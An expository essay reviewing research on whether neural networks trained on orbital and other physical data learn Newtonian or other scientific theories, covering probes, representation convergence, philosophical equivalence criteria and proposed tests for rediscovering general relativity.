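For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They represented each system as a sequence of positions at regular time intervals and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 narrow bins, so the network chose among bins as a language model chooses among words.

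The network accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions in solar systems outside its training data. That figure is slightly inflated because planets move only a short way between observations. But the network's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet stays where it is.

To find out whether the network had learned Newton's theory, the researchers studied how it learned new tasks, without looking at its activations. Scientists use a theory to draw conclusions from little data. Someone who knows Newtonian mechanics, for instance, needs few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on position, velocity and mass. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from examples in some ways and not others. If the network had learned Newton's theory, its inductive bias should favour functions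 of position, velocity and mass.

### The inductive bias probe

The inductive bias probe tests this in four steps:

1. Choose a theory and work out which state it assigns to each input. For a planet and its sun, Newton's theory gives a state made up of their masses, relative position and relative velocity.
2. Invent a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on it, which means training it a little further, and record its predictions for new inputs.
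4. Repeat with many invented datasets, and check whether inputs in the same state get the same predictions while inputs in different states get different ones.

No single dataset has a correct continuation, because many functions fit the same few examples. The evidence comes from the pattern across datasets.

In one of the simpler tests, a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row and moves along them. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" lead to the same state, with the counter on the second square. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on some labelled sequences, and check whether it gives these two the same label. One score measures how well the network treats sequences that end on the same square alike, and a second measures how well it distinguishes sequences that end on different squares. Both are needed because a network that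 gave every sequence the same label would get a perfect first score without distinguishing any states. For each score, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A transformer trained on this game always predicted legal moves, but scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. On the board game Othello, a transformer predicted legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time and scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures. An untrained transformer did no worse on Othello, scoring 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. It scored 0.46 for distinguishing such boards, compared with 0.63 for boards that allow different moves. This makes sense, since it was trained only to predict moves.

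Orbits have a continuous range of states, so the probe needs a measure of degree. Let m_D(x) be the network's prediction for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The measure for two inputs x and x′ is

I(x, x′) = −average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))².

The measure is zero if the two inputs always get the same prediction, and falls below zero as the predictions diverge. The researchers compared it with the same measure for an oracle, a simple learner that is given the true state. They used 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with outputs that were linear functions of the Newtonian state. If the network had worked with that state, the two measures would have risen together. Instead, it often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

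### Five force laws from one network

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force itself. They gave it 1 per cent of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems and tested it on 1,000 more. They looked for the law its predictions followed using symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran this search on five random samples of the predictions, calling each sample a galaxy.

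| Sample | Formula for the strength of the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not include distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of an oracle that used the true state to find the two most similar training examples and averaged them.

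Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that the network's force predictions follow no simple law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same set of test systems, so the predictions follow one function, however complicated. If no short formula fits that function, symbolic regression will return whichever poor approximation happens to suit each sample. The table therefore does not show that the network contains five laws.

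The researchers also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt called the numbers "outcomes" without saying that they were forces, so a model had to recognise Newton's law from ten values. The test did not measure whether a model could state the law when asked.

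### What the probe can establish

With finitely many states, the probe tests something close to definitional equivalence, restricted to the vocabulary for states. If the network respects states perfectly, the theory's states determine every distinction the network makes, and if it also distinguishes states perfectly, those distinctions determine the theory's states. The probe does not depend on how the network stores the states, so a change of units or notation alone should not cause a failure.

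But the probe does not test laws. Newton's and Lagrange's versions of mechanics assign the same states to a planet, so a network that passed could have learned either version.

A failure can also have more than one explanation. In the orbit experiment, the invented outputs were linear functions of position, velocity and mass. A network could have all the same information but describe an orbit by the size and shape of its ellipse and the planet's place on it. The outputs would then be complicated functions of the quantities the network used, and it might extrapolate badly. The network might also compute forces internally but fail to use them during fine-tuning. The probe does not reveal which theory the network has instead, because the investigator must propose each candidate, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

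Another difficulty is that no network could work out a planet's mass from the positions. The simulations leave out the planets' pull on one another and on the sun, so a planet's mass has no effect on its path. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known force values from each test system in the training data. Within one system the force is a constant divided by r², so one value is enough to fix the constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move and their masses affect their paths. This network did no better on the probe, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁/exp(r). Missing information about mass is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the failure.

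### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in how the original network was built and trained, and made three changes.

The first change was to replace the bins with continuous coordinates. A network that uses bins starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the original network, the best linear probe for a coordinate reached an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. In the network's internal representation, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. A network needs an accurate map of positions to calculate distances or forces.

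Liu and colleagues measured this effect on a simpler dataset, the motion of a weight on a spring. With V bins and D training examples, the probe's error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

So doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times larger, and the network needs a little more than twice as much data to make up for it.

The second change was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that build up when a network predicts from its own predictions. The predicted planet often ends up in the sun or flies off to infinity. A network trained on noisy positions learns to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins for every training set size.

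Their third change was to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short interval τ, Newton's theory implies approximately that

next position = 2 × present position − previous position + τ² × acceleration,

and the acceleration depends only on the present position. Two positions are therefore enough. The researchers compared networks that could see only the last two positions with networks that could see 100.

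To tell Kepler's approach from Newton's, they trained linear probes for Newtonian quantities (the strength of the force and its two components) and Keplerian ones (the ellipse's semi-major and semi-minor axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the major axis and whose length depends on how stretched the ellipse is). The table gives the approximate R² of the best probe across all layers.

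| Positions the network could see | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the long context encoded the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly, while the network with the short context did the reverse. At lengths in between, one pattern gradually replaced the other. The long-context network also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise, so a comparison based only on prediction would have favoured the Keplerian network.

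This is good evidence that small choices in training affect which quantities a network computes. A linear probe would not find the force in the input itself, because calculating force from position requires dividing by the cube of the distance. But the researchers did not test whether changing the encoded force changes the predicted position, so the probes do not prove that the network uses the force. Every planet in their data also orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. They chose a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two, but scientists studying an unfamiliar system would not know which restriction to impose.

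Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network with a Newtonian mechanism could predict reliably in conditions very different from its training.

### Whether separately trained networks agree

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) built networks that could learn different theories and trained many copies, which they called AI scientists, from different random starting points. For each physical system, part of the network learns one function S of position x and velocity y, which could be a Lagrangian, a Hamiltonian or something else. A final layer, shared by all the systems, computes 172 expressions from x, y and the rates of change of S, then learns how to add them up to predict the acceleration.

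This format can express both standard theories. For a spring with mass and stiffness 1, the Hamiltonian S = ½y² + ½x² gives the right acceleration, −x, if the final layer takes −∂S/∂x. The Lagrangian S = ½y² − ½x² gives it if the final layer divides ∂S/∂x by the second derivative of S with respect to y, which is 1. Many odd mixtures also give the right acceleration. One network trained on the spring gave significant weight to 42 expressions, most of them nearly proportional to one another, although −x alone would have been enough.

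To compare networks, the researchers ran each on 512 inputs, recorded the 172 weighted expressions, and reduced them to the single combination that varied most. They then calculated how strongly this combination correlated between networks. Across 50 networks trained on the same system, most correlations were close to 1, and most of the others were close to −1, which means the same pattern with its sign reversed. The researchers took this to mean that the networks had learned the same theory.

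That standard is too loose. According to an appendix to the paper, the combination is mainly the true acceleration for the four simple systems in this comparison. All accurate networks must produce the true acceleration, so a high correlation shows little more than matching predictions.

In their other, more informative test, the researchers fitted each learned S to a weighted sum of the kinetic and potential energy. They counted the theory as Hamiltonian if the two weights had the same sign and as Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. More than 90 per cent of the networks trained only on the spring or the pendulum were Hamiltonian. When the training included gravitation, a spring obeying special relativity and two invented systems, most became Lagrangian. For a double pendulum, two expressions from the Lagrangian theory matched the networks' workings with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73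 for the Hamiltonian one. For the relativistic spring alone, both R² values were above 0.999.

Fu and colleagues point out that their choice of coordinates explains much of this shift. The networks received positions and velocities, which suit Lagrange's equations. Hamilton's equations need momentum, and in relativity momentum is not proportional to velocity, so a Hamiltonian network could not have predicted the relativistic systems accurately. The networks also shared the same design and differed only in their initial parameters. The experiment shows that several theories can fit a simple system and that harder systems rule some of them out, but it is weaker evidence that networks prefer Lagrange's theory. Barrett found that whether the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian theories are equivalent depends on how one interprets them, so the shift may not be a change of theory.

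### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers outside physics have also studied agreement between networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. On this view, a photograph and its caption are both partial records of the same world, and a good enough network will learn the same model of that world from either kind of data.

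Huh and colleagues' main evidence used nearest neighbours. Given 1,000 captioned pictures, their method lists, for each picture, the ten others that an image network represents most similarly and the ten whose captions a language network represents most similarly. The score is the share of items that appear on both lists, averaged over all the pictures. Language networks that predicted text better had higher scores with image networks. Among 78 image networks, those that could solve more tasks resembled one another more. They suggested that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

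Later tests have narrowed this claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways that size alone raises similarity scores. Measures that compare whole sets of activations give even unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the number of activations per layer. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. On centred kernel alignment, a widely used measure of overall similarity, the correction lowered the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. When they compared nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that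 networks are becoming more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

Even that may overstate the agreement, because ten neighbours out of about 1,000 pictures is a coarse test. The closest available match to a photograph of a car may just be another car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 15 million pictures. The score between an image network and a language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. In a collection that large, the nearest match may be a car in the same pose for an image network, but a caption about the same model of car for a language network. Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the collection. The networks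 therefore share broad categories but organise the items within them differently.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that networks converge in how inputs relate to one another across the whole collection, contrary to the idea that they agree only about near neighbours. It also finds that convergence is weaker under measures that require closer agreement on distances.

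Networks that share a design can look alike even when they have learned nothing about the world. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 for similarity to one another, while trained ones scored 0.612.

Philosophical critics have objected to the hypothesis itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because the distribution of events in the world is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation measures cannot determine whether a state represents one thing or a mixture of the things that trigger it. The engineer had the same difficulty with a unit that tracked both velocity and momentum.

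Most of this work concerns networks that represent still pictures or text, whereas a scientific theory also describes how things change. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested networks that predict what happens after an action, in tasks such as pushing a block or moving a rope. Each network had a fixed encoder, which processed images, and a trained predictor. The encoders came from different image networks, but the predictors all had the same design. When the encoders were transformers, the predictors generally became more alike as they learned. The predictor paired with a ResNet, an older kind of image network, stayed different from the others. It also planned badly, succeeding at the block task 26 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the best network.

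The researchers also joined part of one trained network to part of another through a small adapter, and several combinations still planned well. This is better evidence than a similarity score because it shows that one network can use another's states. But the adapter was also trained, so it may have done some of the translation. The predicting parts also shared a design, which may explain some of the similarity.

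### Networks trained on molecules and materials

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations of 59 networks that take in molecules, materials, proteins or ordinary text. Some networks receive the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others receive a string of letters and symbols that encodes a molecule. The representations of these two kinds were more alike than those of any image and language networks in the 2024 study. Among networks that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones also had representations closer to those of the best network.

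On materials like those in their training data, weak networks represented different information from one another. On much larger and more complex molecules than most of the networks had trained on, nearly all of them performed poorly but represented almost the same information. Their representations left out important chemistry, so agreement between networks is not a sign that they are right.

Disagreement between networks can be hard to interpret too. One network, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them unlike the other accurate networks. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and another network with a more typical representation did better on a more varied test. Without that test, the evidence would have been equally consistent with MACE-OFF having learned a sound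 alternative theory.

On familiar inputs, networks trained on the same data resembled one another more than networks with the same design did, but on unfamiliar inputs the design mattered more. The researchers conclude that networks for materials are still limited by their data and "not yet foundational". The study compares networks only with one another, so it doesn't test whether the representation they share resembles a chemist's theory.

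### Letting a network choose the variables

In all the physics experiments described so far, the researchers chose the variables, either as inputs or as quantities to probe for. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data* (2022), Boyuan Chen and colleagues had a network find its own variables using only video of moving systems, from pendulums to flames. The method first estimated how many variables each system needed, then produced a candidate set of that size.

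The number of variables is easier to interpret than the variables themselves. A swinging pendulum needs two, and physicists would choose its angle and how fast the angle is changing. As with the weight on the spring, other pairs would work equally well, so a network that finds two unfamiliar variables may still have learned the ordinary theory of the pendulum.

Recent work on video often builds some physics into the network, which narrows what the network can learn. *LaWM* (2026) describes a network that learns a Lagrangian and the forces in a scene from real video, then predicts the next moment using Lagrange's equations. This makes its predictions easier to interpret, but it is not evidence that networks tend towards Lagrange's theory, because the designers required the network to use a Lagrangian. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested video networks trained without such a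 requirement and found that they reproduce physical laws to varying degrees.

Wang (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, compared small networks with and without general physical structure built in, using electromagnetic fields, charged particles and shallow water. The structured networks learned the specific laws of each system from data, and predicted correctly when Wang changed quantities such as the strength of gravity to values outside the training data. Networks of the same size without that structure did no better than chance. But the structured networks failed when Wang changed something without supplying a rule for how it enters the equations, with errors seven to a billion times larger than on familiar data. Networks that received the missing rule succeeded.

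## The criteria applied to machine models of a planet's orbit

A single planet's orbit is simple enough to work out by hand and test against every criterion. In this example, the sun stays fixed, and the units make the gravitational constant times the sun's mass equal to 1. In Newton's theory, a planet at distance r accelerates towards the sun at 1/r². The planet starts at distance 1, moving at speed 1.2 at right angles to the line from the sun.

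### One orbit described in two ways

The planet's energy, per unit of its mass, is

E = v²/2 − 1/r = 0.72 − 1 = −0.28.

A negative energy means that the planet cannot escape. Its sideways speed times its distance, h, is 1.2 at the start and never changes. These two numbers give the size and shape of the ellipse:

- a = −1/(2E) = 1/0.56 ≈ 1.79
- e = √(1 + 2Eh²) = √(1 − 0.8064) = 0.44

The semi-major axis, a, is half the ellipse's longest diameter. The eccentricity, e, is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the ellipse becomes more stretched. The planet's distance from the Sun ranges from a(1 − e) = 1 at its closest point, where it starts, to a(1 + e) = 2.57 at its farthest. If the unit of distance is the Earth's distance from the Sun, the planet's year is about 2.4 Earth years.

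Astronomers call a and e orbital elements. A full set for motion in a plane also includes the direction ω from the sun to the closest point, the angle θ that the planet has travelled from there, and whether it moves clockwise or anticlockwise. The elements determine the planet's position and velocity:

- h = √(a(1 − e²))
- r = h²/(1 + e cos θ)
- sideways speed = h/r
- outward speed = (e sin θ)/h

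At the start, θ = 0 gives h = 1.2, r = 1, a sideways speed of 1.2 and no outward speed, as it should. At θ = 90 degrees, the distance is 1.44, the sideways speed is 0.83, the outward speed is 0.37, and the energy is still −0.28.

### What to fix before comparing

The planet's position relative to the sun must mean the same thing in every theory. Otherwise, even a theory that replaces gravity with a spring force would be definitionally equivalent to Newton's, because with enough mathematics each theory can define the path the other predicts from the same starting position and velocity.

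We also have to decide what a model is, and Weatherall points out that philosophers have not been consistent about this. In work on electromagnetism and general relativity, a model is usually a complete history of the universe, while in work on Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics it is a space of all possible states, with a rule for how they change. He finds this troubling because a textbook account of a theory may not settle which structures are its models.

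Here, a model is the complete history of one planet. Each history has an arrow to itself, and we add arrows between different histories only if we decide that they describe the same situation. The version of Newton's theory used here has only positions and velocities relative to the sun, although Newton believed in absolute rest.

### A network that stores orbital elements

Imagine a network whose activations encode the orbital elements. In the theory extracted from it, a, e and ω are constant, and θ changes at the rate h/r². For closed orbits that are not circular, this theory meets all four criteria. The formulas above define position and velocity from the elements. In the other direction, the arrow with components

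(h·v_y − x/r, −h·v_x − y/r)

points from the sun to the planet's closest point and has length e. Here h is positive for anticlockwise motion and negative for clockwise. For the example planet, the arrow is (0.44, 0).

The restriction to closed orbits matters because a planet with a starting speed of √2, about 1.41, has zero energy and no semi-major axis. Even among closed orbits, ω is undefined when the starting speed is exactly 1, because the orbit is then circular, with no closest point and an arrow of length zero. Near that speed, a tiny change can turn ω by 180 degrees, since the arrow is about (0.02, 0) at a speed of 1.01 and about (−0.02, 0) at 0.99.

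For circular orbits, the result depends on what the network stores for ω. If it always stores 0, Newton's theory can define ω by cases, and the theories remain definitionally equivalent. But the network might store any value for ω and adjust θ to match. A planet at 90 degrees from some fixed direction could then have ω = 30 and θ = 60, or ω = 50 and θ = 40. One Newtonian history would correspond to many histories in the network's theory, and Newton's theory could not define ω. The theories would then be neither definitionally nor Morita equivalent. They would also not be categorically equivalent, unless we treated ω as surplus structure and added arrows between histories that differ only in the choice of ω. A designer can avoid this problem by having the network store the two components of the arrow and measure the planet's angle from a fixed direction.

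A linear probe would find a and e in this network but probably not the velocity, which depends on products and ratios of the orbital elements. An intervention could also mislead an engineer. A push that raises the planet's speed from 1.2 to 1.3 changes a from 1.79 to 3.23 and e from 0.44 to 0.69, so the engineer has to change both numbers together to imitate it. Changing a alone would make the planet jump from distance 1 to distance 1.81.

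### A network with ellipses but no force

Kepler's laws describe a planet's motion without mentioning force. They state that the orbit is an ellipse, that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the square of the planet's year is proportional to a³, where a is the orbit's semi-major axis. Suppose the theory extracted from another network consists of these laws, with the right constant in the last one, and treats orbits as one of its sorts of object.

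For a single planet, this theory can define force per unit of mass as the rate of change of velocity. Newton's law then follows. Because equal areas are swept in equal times, h is constant and there is no sideways acceleration. The outward acceleration is r̈ − h²/r³, where r̈ is the rate of change of the outward speed. For an ellipse,

r̈ = h²/r³ − h²/(p r²), where p = a(1 − e²),

so the outward acceleration is −(h²/p)/r². Kepler's law about the length of the year makes h²/p the same for every orbit, and in these units it is 1.

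The two theories make the same predictions about one planet but are not definitionally equivalent, because Newton's theory has no sort for orbits. They are Morita equivalent, because Newton's theory can define an orbit as a list of three numbers: *a* and the two components of the arrow. They are also categorically equivalent, because each path belongs to exactly one history in each theory.

A second planet with a gravitational parameter of 0.001, about the same fraction of the sun's as Jupiter's, would also pull on the first. When the planets are 0.5 apart, Newton's theory gives a pull of 0.004, compared with the sun's pull of 1 at distance 1. The other theory doesn't predict this pull, so once the second planet is added, the theories are no longer empirically equivalent and fail the other criteria as well. Weatherall warns that one could force theories to be equivalent by artificially restricting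 which measurements count, and limiting the comparison to a lone planet comes close to that. Arana Segura would also look at how each theory can be extended. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune by using Newton's theory to explain why Uranus strayed from its expected path, and Kepler's laws offered no way to do this.

A probe on this network would find the size and shape of the ellipse, and a flexible enough probe could also calculate the force from the position. Changing the physical system is more informative than probing the network. If the sun's mass doubled at the start, Newton's theory implies that *a* would fall to 0.78 and that the starting point would become the planet's farthest point from the sun. The network's theory has no term for the sun's mass, so it cannot predict either change.

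### A network with a rule for each range of orbits

Suppose a third network has one rule for orbits with a semi-major axis between 1.5 and 2, another for 2 to 2.5, and so on. The pull is 1.002/r² in the first range and 0.999/r² in the next. Each rule is accurate to within a fraction of 1 per cent. But for the example planet, the first rule makes the year 0.9 per cent too short, so after ten orbits the predicted position is about 9 per cent of an orbit ahead. This theory fails all four criteria because its predictions are wrong.

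If every rule were exactly 1/r² and the ranges covered all orbits, the theory would meet all four criteria. A list that repeats the same law for every range has the same consequences as one general law, and none of the criteria depends on simplicity. An engineer may still care about the difference, because a network that learns each rule separately may have no good rule for an orbit outside its training data.

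Interventions can reveal both versions. A push that raises the planet's speed from 1.2 to 1.25 increases a from 1.79 to 2.29, which puts the planet in the next range. The inexact network then reduces the pull at distance 1 from 1.002 to 0.999, whereas in Newton's theory the pull does not depend on speed. In the exact network the pull would stay the same. However, the engineer could disable the units that handle one range and find that the network still predicted orbits in the others.

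### A network with absolute rest

The last network's theory is Newton's plus a constant velocity w of the sun relative to absolute rest. The example planet starts with an absolute speed of 1.2 if w is 0, and 4.2 if w is 3 in the planet's direction of motion. Its positions relative to the sun are the same in both cases.

The theory is empirically equivalent to Newton's, but each Newtonian history corresponds to several histories in this theory, one for each value of w. Newton's theory therefore cannot define w, even if we add new sorts. The two theories are categorically equivalent only if we add arrows between histories that differ in nothing but w.

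If the network's theory includes the statement that w is always 3 in a certain direction, that statement can be added to Newton's theory as an explicit definition of w, and all four criteria are met. So, strangely, a theory is equivalent to Newton's if it includes a definite, untestable claim about the sun's absolute velocity, but not if it leaves that velocity open. A theory that sets w to 5 would also pass, although it contradicts the one that sets it to 3, as in Teitel's example of the universe's centre of mass.

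An engineer could not train an ordinary probe for w, because nobody knows the correct values to use as labels. If the network had a unit that stored w, changing that unit's activation would not affect any predicted position. This would show that the unit is idle in this task, so an engineer might reasonably leave it out of the extracted theory.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Network's theory and range of cases | Empirical | Definitional | Morita | Categorical |
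|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements, without circular orbits | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Elements, with a leftover angle for circular orbits | yes | no | no | only if the angle does not count |
| Ellipses, one planet | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ellipses, planets that attract each other | no | no | no | no |
| Separate rules with small errors | no | no | no | no |
| Separate rules, all exact | yes | yes | yes | yes |
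| Absolute rest, velocity left open | yes | no | no | only if the velocity does not count |
| Absolute rest, velocity fixed | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Whether a model matches the theory of ellipses depends most on the range of cases considered. With one planet, the criteria disagree only about which definitions are permitted. The choice of which states count as the same affects how the criteria treat the leftover angle and the absolute velocity.

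Those two rows of the table are identical because no prediction depends on either quantity. Yet few people would object to discarding the leftover angle, while Newton's followers and Leibniz argued at length over absolute motion. People treat the two numbers differently because of what they think each one represents.

### Testing for general relativity

After astronomers allow for the pull of the other planets, Mercury's closest point to the Sun still advances by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, accounts for the difference. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, October 2026) describes a test proposed by Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind. To pass, a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity on its own.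 Hassabis considers this a test of artificial general intelligence, by which he means the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Semafor, he wants a system that can form a new concept and not just extrapolate from what people already know.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern language model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove its later knowledge. Several groups have therefore trained new models on old texts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to test for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but a wrong answer is evidence against one only if the model can recall earlier events.

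Early attempts at rediscovery have mostly failed. According to the Chinese newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), Michael Hla trained a model on pre-1900 texts and gave it evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it usually only imitated the language of old physics. The article also describes a model with a 1930 cutoff that could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

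*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models lack a mechanism for abduction, the step from scarce evidence to a new explanatory hypothesis. The failures of models trained on old texts are weak evidence for this, because those models were small and a much more capable one might do better with the same texts. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters as the largest of this kind that its makers know of.

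Running the test properly requires deciding first what output would count as general relativity. The right figure for the advance of Mercury's closest point to the Sun would not be enough, because a system could fit that number without finding Einstein's theory. Astronomers knew the figure well before 1911, and in 1894 Asaph Hall showed that a small change to Newton's law could produce it. If the pull falls off as 1/r^(2 + δ), the closest point of a nearly circular orbit advances by about πδ radians per revolution. Mercury makes about 415 revolutions per century, so Hall's value of δ = 0.00000016 gives an advance of 43 seconds of arc per century.

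A familiar formula would not be enough to establish a match either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model had to choose which of two accounts reinterpreted an established theory. With the names removed, the model did no better than chance overall, but it always chose relativity over Lorentz's ether because it recognised the expression 1/√(1 − v²), which Lorentz had also used. Examiners who look for a well-known formula could similarly credit a system with a theory it does not have.

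The system might also have the right ideas but the wrong equations. In 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a theory in which gravity was already part of the geometry of spacetime, but it gave an advance of only 18 seconds of arc for Mercury. That theory is not empirically equivalent to Einstein's 1915 theory, so it should not pass, however similar their ideas seem.

The bending of starlight by the Sun is a better test of prediction. Einstein's 1911 paper gave a deflection of 0.83 arcseconds, while general relativity gives about 1.75, so the training data could contain the wrong answer but not the right one. Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped test a network on orbits, wants to judge scientific AI systems by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as by their predictions, according to 张. By his standard, a list of separately fitted rules would be worse than a single law, though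 the formal criteria cannot distinguish the two.

Examiners should not insist on Einstein's notation either. Weatherall remarks that general relativity today is radically different from the theory as Einstein and his collaborators understood it, so even the theory to be matched is not fixed. The most sensible requirement is that the system state its equations and explain how to measure the quantities in them, and that physicists can then derive Einstein's equations and the bending of light without adding anything. A system that wrote its theory as an Einstein algebra should pass. A system that produced teleparallel gravity is harder to judge, because that theory makes the same predictions as general relativity, at least locally, but is not categorically equivalent to it. Strictly speaking, the system would have found a different theory, but it would be odd to conclude that it had not made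 the kind of discovery Hassabis has in mind.
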